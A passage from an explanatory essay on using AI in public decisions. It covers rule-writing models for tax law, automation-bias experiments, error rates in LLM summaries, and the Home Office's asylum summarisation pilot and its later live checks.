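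The method suits decisions in which one kind of error is much worse than the other. A company can tolerate a delayed payment to a supplier, but for a family that needs help with this month's rent, a hold may be nearly as harmful as a refusal.

### Tax cases with a solver

Tax law is a harder test because the rules are long and the answer is an exact amount. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used 100 invented cases under nine sections of the American tax code. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the tax owed to the nearest dollar.

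They tried two ways of using a solver, a rule engine for rules and facts written in formal logic. In one, the model translated both the law and the case into logic. In the other, people had already translated the law, and the model translated only the facts of the case, with five similar solved cases as examples. If the program failed to run, the system gave no answer. They also had a model answer directly, either once or twice. When it answered twice, they accepted the answer only if both matched.

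| GPT-5 | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers once | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Answers twice, and the answers must match | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| Translates the law and the facts for the solver | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translates only the facts, with rules written by people | 86 | 9 | 5 |

The system gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the model alone when people wrote the rules. When GPT-5 wrote them, there were fewer right and wrong answers, because a third of the cases got no answer. Asking GPT-5 twice, without any solver, cut the wrong answers to 9. So some of the apparent advantage of rules may come from being able to decline to answer.

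The benefit also varied with the model. GPT-4.1 gave 48 right answers on its own and 87 with the human-written rules, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74 to 40. OpenAI's o3 rose from 56 to 75 even when it translated the law itself. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that models trained to write out long reasoning may be worse at the simpler job of copying a pattern from examples.

The comparison favors the solver in two ways. The model that answered directly got no solved examples, so the gain doesn't come from the rules alone. People had also edited the nine sections to remove ambiguity and translated them into the same logic program that defines the right answers, so the rules could not be wrong in the test, although rules used in a tax office can be.

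Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what errors would cost a company that promised to pay for them. They counted any overpaid tax in full and a 20 per cent penalty on serious underpayments. Each unanswered case cost 270 dollars, the average cost of filing a return in the United States. GPT-5 alone cost 299 dollars per case, more than answering no cases, though a few large errors make that figure very uncertain. With human-written rules, the cost was about 16 dollars per case.

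### Who writes the rules?

People have written most such rules by hand, which is slow and expensive. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) cites Direct File, the US government's tax filing system, which cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. OpenTaxSolver, a free program for US tax returns, has more than 16,000 lines of code.

Han and colleagues had models write the rules instead. In their system, a model uses the official instructions to write a small function for each box on a tax form. Software then runs the functions on completed returns and compares every box with the correct value. If a box is wrong, the model rewrites only that box's function. The researchers tested the finished program on accountant-prepared returns that the system had never used.

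These test returns supply the taxpayer's details as structured data, so the results concern writing and applying rules, not reading documents. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38 per cent of returns entirely right when it calculated them directly, and 66 per cent when it could also search the web. Its first draft of the rules got 95 per cent right, and the corrected rules got 100 per cent right.

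No other model reached 100 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64 per cent of returns right when it calculated them directly with web search, but 52.5 per cent with its first draft of the rules. Correcting the rules box by box raised this to 85 per cent, and an ordinary method in which the model debugged the whole program raised it to 95 per cent. Judging by the percentages, the direct calculations and the written rules do not seem to have been scored on the same number of returns, so the gap between them is approximate.

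Tax forms are an unusually good starting point, as Han and colleagues point out. Officials have already turned the statute into regulations, guidance and finally instructions that an ordinary taxpayer can follow, so much of the interpretation is done. A council that has only the text of its housing scheme would have to do that interpretation first.

Handschuh and colleagues also let a model draft rules, but leave it to a person to adopt them. Software checks each draft against cases that the model can't see and returns an error message if the draft fails. In each of five runs, the model turned a sentence about expense claims into a rule that passed all six hidden cases, three times at the first attempt and twice after one correction. The first correction worked 5 out of 10 times when the error message was only that a semicolon was expected, and all 10 times when the message included an explanation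 of how to use the semicolon.

### How law goes wrong on its way into code

A program can pass its tests and still contain wrong rules. Han and colleagues took 50 boxes at random from Claude Opus 5.5's tax programs and compared each with the reference code, using a mathematical proof or a counterexample to show whether the two always gave the same result. They did for 43 boxes. The model had made an error in six of the other seven. In the last, the error was in the reference code, which gave certain widowed taxpayers 400,000 dollars of a benefit instead of the 200,000 in the instructions.

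Tests miss such errors because they run only part of the program. Many rules have branches, such as one calculation for married couples and another for single people. The tax returns used to correct the programs tested 44 per cent of these branches, and those used for the final score tested 73 per cent. A program can therefore get a perfect score with about a quarter of its branches untested.

When a wrong rule applies, it affects everyone in the same position. GPT-5.5's program for the 2024 tax year got 91 per cent of boxes right but only 35 per cent of complete returns. The main cause was an error in one line, which calculates the refund, so every taxpayer owed a refund got a wrong result. A model that decides each case separately would probably scatter its errors more widely. A shared error does more damage while it lasts, but the office can correct it for everyone at once.

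Other failures come from unclear sources. Vera Zúñiga had to choose a reading of the troponin levels in the HEART score because the original description was ambiguous. His code for Cockcroft-Gault, a formula for kidney function, reproduced only 51 per cent of the benchmark's categories from the benchmark's own inputs. Both programs calculated correctly, but they used different definitions of the patient's weight, which is part of the formula. The benchmark switches between actual, ideal and adjusted weight depending on the patient's build.

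Software can find some faults in a set of rules, such as a rule that can never apply, without running any cases. In tests with planted faults, Handschuh and colleagues found that the software caught every fault of this structural kind. Models that reviewed the same rules written as ordinary code or as prompts found a rule that could never apply in only 2 or 3 of 10 sets of 64 rules. When a rule was missing, models that reviewed the rules themselves noticed in 3 of 10 sets, and models that reviewed code or prompts never did.

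Models were more useful for checking a rule change against its stated purpose. In a pilot, a model read explanations of rule changes alongside the decisions each change had altered. It found the planted contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews and raised no false alarm in 29 of 30 reviews without one, though the contradictions were obvious and the texts short.

None of these checks covers cases that the rule writers did not foresee, or fills the gap in the scheme's definition of a household. The programmer who writes the rule fills that gap for every student in the town, perhaps without realising it.

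## Do people decide better from prepared information than from a recommendation?

If Lind's town leaves the decision to a caseworker, it could show her the five fields alone or put "Recommend award" above them. Experiments with older automation, such as cockpit warning systems, suggest that people do best with a recommendation when it is right. A wrong recommendation often does more harm than information alone, though not in every experiment.

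### Eighteen experiments combined

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the lumberjack's observation that taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them co-wrote. Each experiment compared at least two *degrees of automation*. An aid has a higher degree if it does more of the work within one of the four stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action, or if it also covers a later stage.

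The original experiments rarely reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis works with rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by how well people performed. Two conditions shared a rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. A measure called Kendall's tau then shows how well the two rankings agree. If *C* pairs of conditions are in the same order in both rankings, *D* pairs are in opposite orders, and *T* of the *P* pairs are tied on performance, then

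τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P* × (*P* − *T*)).

Suppose people perform equally well with the two less automated of three aids and better with the most automated one. Performance is better with the more automated aid in two of the three pairs and tied in the other, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Tau would be 1 if performance rose with every increase in automation and −1 if it fell with every increase. The researchers averaged these values across experiments.

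| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what state the system is in) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These averages measure how consistently the results point in the same direction, not how large the effects are. An aid that prevents one error in a hundred can have the same tau as one that prevents fifty if both results are statistically significant. The results for situation awareness were also mixed. Four experiments found no effect and two found an improvement.

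The meta-analysis concludes that harm is most likely when an aid goes beyond analysing information and selects the action, which is also the difference between a split design and a recommendation design. In six experiments that included both kinds of aid, the average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed.

The second figure is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, and one that also carried out the actions once the user agreed. When the researchers took the aids away, people who had used the first two controlled the system better than they had at the start, while those who had used the third did slightly worse. In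 that experiment, the harm came from having the aid carry out actions rather than just recommend them.

A breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong answer. Lind's caseworker knows when the model is out of service and reads the file herself, but she may have no warning when it gives the wrong household size.

### Choosing a target

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested the effect of wrong answers in a simulated battle. Participants saw a map with enemy units, friendly units, artillery and a headquarters, and had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to fight it.

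One aid listed the possible pairings with facts about each, such as the distance between the two units, and left the choice to the participant. The other three made recommendations. One ranked all the pairings, another showed the best three, and the third showed only the best one. The aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

When the aids were right, all of them made people's choices more accurate, and more specific recommendations helped more. Recommendations also made people faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the plain list. In an earlier air-defence experiment, Crocoll and Coury found a similar difference between giving people information about a target and giving them a recommendation on how to identify it.

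Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people given only information still have to work out the value of each option, with the raw data in view. People given a recommendation may stop looking for other options. The harm was greater with aids that were right 80 per cent of the time than with those right 60 per cent of the time, probably because people rely more on an aid that fails less often.

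Whether a recommendation produces more right decisions overall depends on how often it is right. Let *r* be that probability. Let *g* be the accuracy that people gain from a right recommendation, compared with having information alone, and *l* the accuracy they lose from a wrong one. The recommendation is better on average if

*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *l*.

At 60 per cent reliability, the loss can be up to 1.5 times the gain before the recommendation becomes the worse choice. At 80 per cent it can be up to 4 times the gain, and at 98 per cent up to 49 times. More reliable advice may increase the loss, since people check it less, but the loss cannot exceed 100 percentage points. A recommendation that is almost always right will therefore usually give higher average accuracy, unless people decide nearly as well from the information alone. The formula counts all errors equally, so a town that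 considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful award would have to weight them.

### Ice on the wings or on the tail

The second experiment, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), studied 27 commercial pilots in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a *status display* that showed where ice had formed, and one had a *command display* that showed what to do about it.

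Pilots have good reason to want such an aid. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 pilots in which 93 per cent relied mainly on looking for ice, although pilots cannot see some surfaces of the aircraft, such as the tail.

Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight and nowhere in four. The aids were right 70 per cent of the time. Both displays helped pilots when the aid was right, but made them do worse than the group without an aid when it was wrong. The harm was greater with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots mostly went wrong by following the aid even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it.

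Bragg, Sarter and colleagues report how often pilots stalled, meaning that the wing or tail stopped producing enough lift. Without an aid, pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time. With one, they stalled 18 per cent of the time when it was right and 89 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If these rates apply evenly across the approaches, an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time leads to stalls in about 39 per cent of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), compared with 30 per cent without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to do as well as no aid. These figures combine the two displays, so they don't show how much of the harm from an unreliable aid came from the commands.

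Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add that a command, even one that is sometimes wrong, may be better when a pilot must react at once, as in a stall. A benefits office rarely faces such urgency.

### When one fact settles the answer

The status display did harm even though it made no recommendation. A pilot who believes the ice is on the tail has little left to decide, whereas the plain list in the battle experiment left most of the judgement to people. Whether information is safer than a recommendation may therefore depend on how much the information leaves people to decide.

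The experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports this. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, the students had to work out which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair and keep conditions stable. Each group of 14 worked with one of the three aids or with none.

When the aids were right, students who had one identified almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for those without one. Adding recommended actions to the diagnosis did not make students any faster still. They took about 28 seconds to identify a fault with either aid, and 21 seconds with the aid that also carried out actions.

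After 18 correct diagnoses in the experiment, each aid gave a wrong one. Six of the 14 students whose aid gave only a diagnosis followed the wrong one, as did 7 of the 14 whose aid also recommended actions and 5 of the 14 whose aid carried out the actions. These differences were not significant, though with groups of only 14 the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. The wrong diagnosis clearly did harm, but adding a recommendation did not measurably increase it.

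*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. It can occur even when people look at the evidence. Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing.

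For Lind's caseworker, "household size: 1" is more like a diagnosis than a plain list. Once she accepts it, the claim fails. Her office can put the sentence about the son next to the field and confirm from its records that she opened the letter, but neither ensures that she thought about what the sentence means.

Seeing an aid fail may help people more than having access to the evidence. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. The students in the new experiment had received only a warning that the aid was not perfect. A town could therefore train its staff on cases that include some deliberately wrong fields or recommendations.

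More automation doesn't always make people less careful. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (also described by Manzey and colleagues), one aid acted by itself unless the user stopped it, while another only recommended actions. People spent longer checking the diagnoses of the aid that acted by itself. They also coped better when that aid broke down than when the other did. But the aid that acted by itself also gave people a fixed time to object, which may explain the difference.

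### Do the results hold for experienced staff?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work. Only four of its 18 experiments used participants who were not students. In one of these, the icing experiment, performance improved with more automation as long as the aid was right. Two others, one with air traffic controllers and one with military personnel, found no effect on any measure. In the fourth, performance fell as automation increased, even though the automation was working.

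Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the pattern themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Contrary to the meta-analysis, more automation raised the crews' situation awareness. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

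Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The automation, a computerised guide to the plant's procedures, never failed. The failure was in a valve in the plant, and a more capable guide might well help a crew deal with that. The study measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings showed, so they could answer from general knowledge of the plant. It did not measure performance when everything worked normally, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real effect. The operators did report feeling less involved as automation increased, which fits the meta-analysis.

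The reply is convincing about the valve study, because a study in which the aid is never wrong can't show what happens when the aid is wrong. But the reply doesn't answer the original objection, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the pattern applies to complex work.

The icing experiment partly answers the objection, because it tested professional pilots in a realistic simulator and found that wrong commands hurt their performance more than wrong information did. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary of the four experiments leaves that result out. The summary follows the meta-analysis in counting performance under normal conditions and after a complete breakdown, so it lists only the benefit that pilots got from correct advice. Still, a comparison between groups of nine pilots is weak evidence for a general rule about experts.

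### From older aids to language models

None of these experiments used a language model. Their aids gave short messages from a fixed set, and most participants worked under time pressure. The aids in the battle and icing experiments were wrong in 20 to 40 per cent of cases, while a model reading payslips might be wrong in 2 per cent. Applying the results to Lind's caseworker is therefore an inference, though it has some support because the proposed causes concern people rather than the machine. Someone who has stopped considering other options may miss a mistake whatever kind of program made it. But a language model can write a fluent argument for its recommendation, which might make a mistake easier to spot or more persuasive, and we can't tell which from experiments with lists and warning lights.

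In Google's study of guardrailed AMIE (2025), a language model interviewed patients without giving individual medical advice, then drafted a summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan for a physician, who made the decision. In simulated consultations, this led to better final decisions than when clinicians working under the same restriction prepared the case. This is a recommendation design, because the physician receives a proposed diagnosis and plan. The result is evidence that a model can prepare a case well. But no group of physicians received the same history without the proposals, so the study doesn't show whether they would have decided better or worse from the history alone.

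The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against each option a person is considering but doesn't recommend one. For Lind's household, it might show that her son lives at college during the week, which favours a household size of one, and that he comes home at weekends, which favours two. The caseworker would then see that the household size needed a decision, which a field containing only "1" wouldn't show.

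The battle experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since the plain list did no measurable harm when it was wrong. But in the life-support experiment, most of the students who made the mistake had the contradictory readings in front of them, which is a reason for doubt. Reading two sides of every question also takes time, and most files leave no doubt about who lives in the household, so a caseworker may soon stop reading either side carefully.

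## Can a summary settle a case before anyone decides it?

A caseworker who works from a summary can weigh only what is in it. Even if the model recommends nothing, its summary can push her towards an outcome by leaving out a fact, stating one more strongly than the source does, or using wording that makes one conclusion seem natural.

Suppose Lind's town asks for a half-page summary of her file instead of five fields. In her letter she wrote, "my son is at college in the week and home at weekends". "Her son is at college" omits the weekends, and "She lives alone" overstates what she wrote. "She claims that her son, who lives at college, visits at weekends" keeps every fact, but "claims" and "visits" favour a household of one. Any of these summaries could lead the caseworker to refuse a claim she might have granted after reading the letter.

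Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. A caseworker can see when the field for savings is empty, but a summary that leaves out savings reads just as smoothly, and she can't spot the gap unless she already knows the file.

### How often summaries go wrong

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to measure overstatement. A typical overstatement turns "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". Most of the models generalised more broadly than the original text even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people, and newer models tended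 to do worse than older ones.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from a model's clinical notes. The rate of invented material was 1.47 per cent, and that of omissions was 3.45 per cent. These figures look far better than those for science summaries, but they are rates per sentence, not per summary. If inventions occur independently across sentences, a 30-sentence note has a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰).

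Both studies used older models, and there is less evidence about current ones. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, mentions an informal test in which he found that four chatbots answering health questions no longer made the errors but still left information out. Summaries with that pattern would be more accurate sentence by sentence but still unsafe to base a decision on.

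A summary can also change what its readers choose. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that people were more willing to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Shoppers have much less reason than caseworkers to go back to the source, so we can infer little about public offices from the size of this effect.

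### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses summaries for far more serious decisions. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. A caseworker then decides the claim. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. According to Illingworth, no published government document names the model.

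This is a split design, since the tool proposes no outcome. But an asylum claim has no equivalent of Lind's five fields. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) explains that the caseworker must first decide whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and whether the claimant really fears it. She must then decide whether persecution is reasonably likely if the claimant goes back. The courts require her to consider every relevant piece of evidence and give it the weight it deserves, "great or little".

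A small detail can therefore matter a great deal, and which detail matters may depend on the rest of the case. Suppose a claimant tells the interviewer that soldiers came to her house "around the spring, I think". If the model summarizes this as "in April", and a letter in the file dates the visit to June, the caseworker may conclude that the claimant is contradicting herself, when in fact the model created the contradiction by making her vague statement precise.

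The barristers' opinion lists several reasons why a model might leave out something important. Models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text. They may judge relevance differently from people, miss what a speaker implies, or misread ambiguous words. They may also do worse with cultures that are poorly represented in English-language text, which is a particular concern for asylum interviews.

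### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot that ran in two decision-making units for eight weeks in May and June 2024 and another eight in September and October. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Over both phases, the caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

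Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. The caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the Home Office chose the two units because they were available, not because they were typical.

Only 26 people answered the first survey. The second got 6 responses, and the Home Office left them out. The published percentages are therefore based on very few people.

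| Answer in the first survey | Share | People, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The summary helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 |
| They would go on using the tool | 65% | 17 |
| It gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 |
| They were not fully confident in the information | 23% | 6 |

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said in interviews that they saved little time because the references were missing.

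Reviewers assessed the quality of a sample of decisions from each group and recorded the results in Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and none of their reasons for not upholding a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the summaries had neither improved nor harmed the decisions.

### Why the finding on quality is weak

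Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9 per cent that they found inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore did not test what caseworkers do with a faulty summary.

A simple formula shows what is missing. Let *f* be the share of summaries with a fault, *u* the share of those faults that the caseworker does not notice, and *d* the share of unnoticed faults that change the outcome. The share of decisions that summaries get wrong is then

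*f* × *u* × *d*.

If 15 per cent of summaries are faulty (*f*), caseworkers miss half the faults (*u*), and one missed fault in ten changes the outcome (*d*), faulty summaries alter 75 in every 10,000 decisions. The values for *u* and *d* are invented, because nobody has published real ones. The specialists removed the faulty summaries, which brought *f* close to zero, so the pilot could not measure *u* or *d*.

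The pilot was also too small to detect an effect of this size. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, gives quality scores for the year to March 2025, which includes both phases of the pilot. Reviewers rated 51 per cent of decisions satisfactory. Another 42 per cent were unsatisfactory but probably had the right outcome, and 7 per cent were unsatisfactory and probably wrong. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 pilot cases, chance could have produced a gap between the groups of up to about 11 percentage points in the share of satisfactory decisions, or about 6 points in the share of probably wrong ones. They checked only a sample, and the evaluation does not give its size.

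The scores are not very reliable. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62 per cent, and nobody could reconcile the two. When senior caseworkers rechecked specialists' quality assessments of decisions, they found only 38 per cent of the assessments satisfactory.

Open Rights Group's barristers criticise the pilot's measure more harshly than it deserves. They take it to mean that a similar proportion of decisions in each group reached the same outcome. The Home Office describes it as the proportion of decisions that reviewers sustained, which suggests that the reviewers judged whether each decision was sound. The barristers are right, though, that the more direct test is whether the summaries included the relevant facts and stated them correctly. The specialists asked this about each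 summary, but the Home Office published only the 9 per cent figure, not the kinds of fault or how serious they were.

The evaluation also relies on interviews in which caseworkers said the summary had not influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of such influence. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it.

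### Does the time saved come from reading less?

Ministers' main defence is that caseworkers must still read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, as the minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer on 28 April 2026. Quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document. The tool cannot decide a claim, and Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, presents it as an aid to casework.

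The barristers reply that if caseworkers had to read the whole transcript to confirm each summary, it is difficult to see how the tool could save any time. Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved had been spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

The figures don't entirely support the critics. A caseworker who relied on the summary alone would need a few minutes, not 49. At about a page a minute, 49 minutes is enough to read a long transcript quickly. People also read faster when they already know what a text is about, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Some may have been rereading interviews they had conducted. In the inspectorate's 2025 survey, 73 per cent of decision-makers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, where the interviewer also decides the claim.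 An interviewer has a fair chance of noticing if the summary leaves out the most important event.

But the same survey gives reasons to doubt that caseworkers always read everything. Of the 252 who answered, 84 per cent said senior managers put quantity first, and 86 per cent disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Half said they did not regularly meet their targets. The survey took place before the Home Office introduced the summaries generally, when only 6 respondents had used them. A rule that caseworkers must read 50 pages is weaker protection when they are behind on their targets and have a one-page version in front of them. Tuckett also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, although the Home Office does not allow it.

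The 23 minutes saved also leave out the time specialists spent checking every summary in the pilot. An office that wanted the same protection in daily use would need the same checks, so it would save less time.

The government has a stronger argument, which its ministers have not made as clearly, that caseworkers without summaries also miss things. Tuckett's inspectors examined 102 case files, all decided before the tool was in general use, and found problems such as poor recording and assessment of relevant facts. Delay also harms claimants, and 62,171 cases covering 80,841 people were waiting for a first decision at the end of September 2025. Even the barristers accept that a tool which makes long transcripts easier to read could improve decisions. An imperfect summary could therefore be worth using, but only if it leaves a busy caseworker better informed than she would be without it, and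 the pilot didn't establish whether it does.

### From pilot to general use

The Home Office gave the policy search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (January 2026) criticised the plan to give them all the summaries too, and reported that the Home Office had refused to release the prompt that controls the summaries. The prompt determines what the model emphasises.

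In March, Open Rights Group published the barristers' opinion that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful in several respects. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers think fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tools and show them the summaries. No court had ruled on this, and a campaigning organisation had commissioned the opinion.

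Members of Parliament then asked about error rates. On 20 April, Norris answered with figures from the pilot: specialists had removed 9 per cent of the summaries, and 23 per cent of users were not fully confident. He added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. On 28 April, he wrote that the summaries had gone into general use the day before, but in another answer published the same day, he wrote that the tool was not yet operational. He also confirmed that the Home Office gives claimants no details of the tools it uses, and said that further evaluations would follow.

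Specialists screened every summary in the Home Office's pilot. The Home Office then moved to general use without that screening, and its only published error rate came from the pilot. The pilot's recommendations were to fix the known limitations first and to collect data continuously in the early stages.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a June briefing for Parliament from SOAS University of London, argues that having a person sign the decision does not solve the problem, because the tools determine what that person sees. It also says that caseworkers do not have to check the output against the source. This seems to contradict Norris, but both could be right. Caseworkers might have to read the transcript but not compare it with the summary line by line. A caseworker who reads the summary first may then look for the same story in the transcript.

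### What the checks on live summaries found

Specialists in the Home Office checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. The results became public through freedom of information requests, and Open Rights Group published them in October. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 per cent failed the first review. A second review covered 56 summaries, and 30 of them failed, which is 15 per cent of the whole sample.

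| | 2024 pilot | Live checks, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
| Judged faulty | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% at the second |
| Grounds for failing a summary | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for finding one's way in the case, or a low score for consistency |
| Did specialists screen every summary before use? | Yes | No |

Open Rights Group concludes that the live error rate is significantly higher than the pilot's. That may be true, but the two checks used different standards. According to the reply that Illingworth quotes, a live summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency. An accurate summary could therefore fail because the specialists didn't find it useful, which would raise the live rate compared with the pilot's.

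The other difference is more worrying. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In live use, the specialists also score each summary for relevance, which includes whether it leaves out the most important facts of the interview, but a low score cannot make it fail. A summary that is consistent and easy to follow can therefore pass without the fact the claim depends on, and the 15 per cent may miss some of the faults most likely to change an outcome.

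Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that the specialists checked just 0.3 per cent of the summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many it produced, so Open Rights Group assumes about 70,000, based on the average number of cases handled each month. If the true number were only 20,000, the share would still be about 1 per cent. The precision of an estimated error rate depends more on the number of checks than on the share of summaries checked. If the sample was random, 203 checks put the second-review failure rate between about 11 and 20 per cent. But checking so few summaries does almost nothing to keep faulty ones away from caseworkers.

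Caseworkers can also report faults to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth attributes the low number to people rarely using the inbox. If the specialists' results were typical, caseworkers must have received many more than seven faulty summaries.

Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools save time overall. Since April 2026, the average monthly number of first decisions has been about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29 per cent. This doesn't show that the summaries slowed decisions, because the number of waiting cases had fallen, many caseworkers leave each year, and the Home Office may have changed its priorities. But it is a reason not to estimate the total time saved by multiplying 23 minutes by the number of cases.

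In late October, a Home Office spokesperson repeated to the magazine *WIRED* that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the department has promised to publish updated evaluations. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but would not confirm whether any will cover the tools.

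### Safeguards that an office can test

An office can link each statement in a summary to the passage it came from. The barristers suggest replacing the summary with an index, which might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as those where the claimant describes torture. The caseworker would then read the claimant's own words, so the model could not overstate or reword them. Software can confirm that the paragraphs exist, and a person can quickly check whether they are about torture.

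Links help least with omissions. If the claimant also describes torture in paragraph 71 and the index leaves it out, the caseworker has no link to follow. She may even be less likely to find the passage, because a page full of references looks thorough. The office can test this with closed or invented cases. It would remove an important fact from some summaries, overstate one in others, and give caseworkers the full transcript as usual. Half the caseworkers would get summaries with links and half without. The share of planted faults they miss is *u*, which the pilot couldn't measure. Comparing the two groups would show whether links lower *u* for each kind of fault.

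Checking a random sample of summaries against their transcripts measures *f*. The checker should read the transcript and write down the important facts before seeing the summary, because the summary may influence what she looks for. At a fault rate of 15 per cent, 203 checks give a margin of about 5 percentage points either way, and a margin of 2 points takes about 1,200 checks. If each check takes 72 minutes, like an unaided review in the pilot, 1,200 checks take 1,440 hours. At 23 minutes saved per case, the summaries would save that much time over about 3,800 cases. The office would need more checks to compare nationalities or languages, and the pilot was too small for those comparisons.

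The office also has to find out which omissions matter. Most of what a good summary leaves out is unimportant, so counting every missing detail would penalise summaries for being short. A missing fact is serious if including it would change the decision. When a spot check finds a missing fact, the office can give one caseworker the unchanged summary and another the same summary with the fact added, then compare their decisions.

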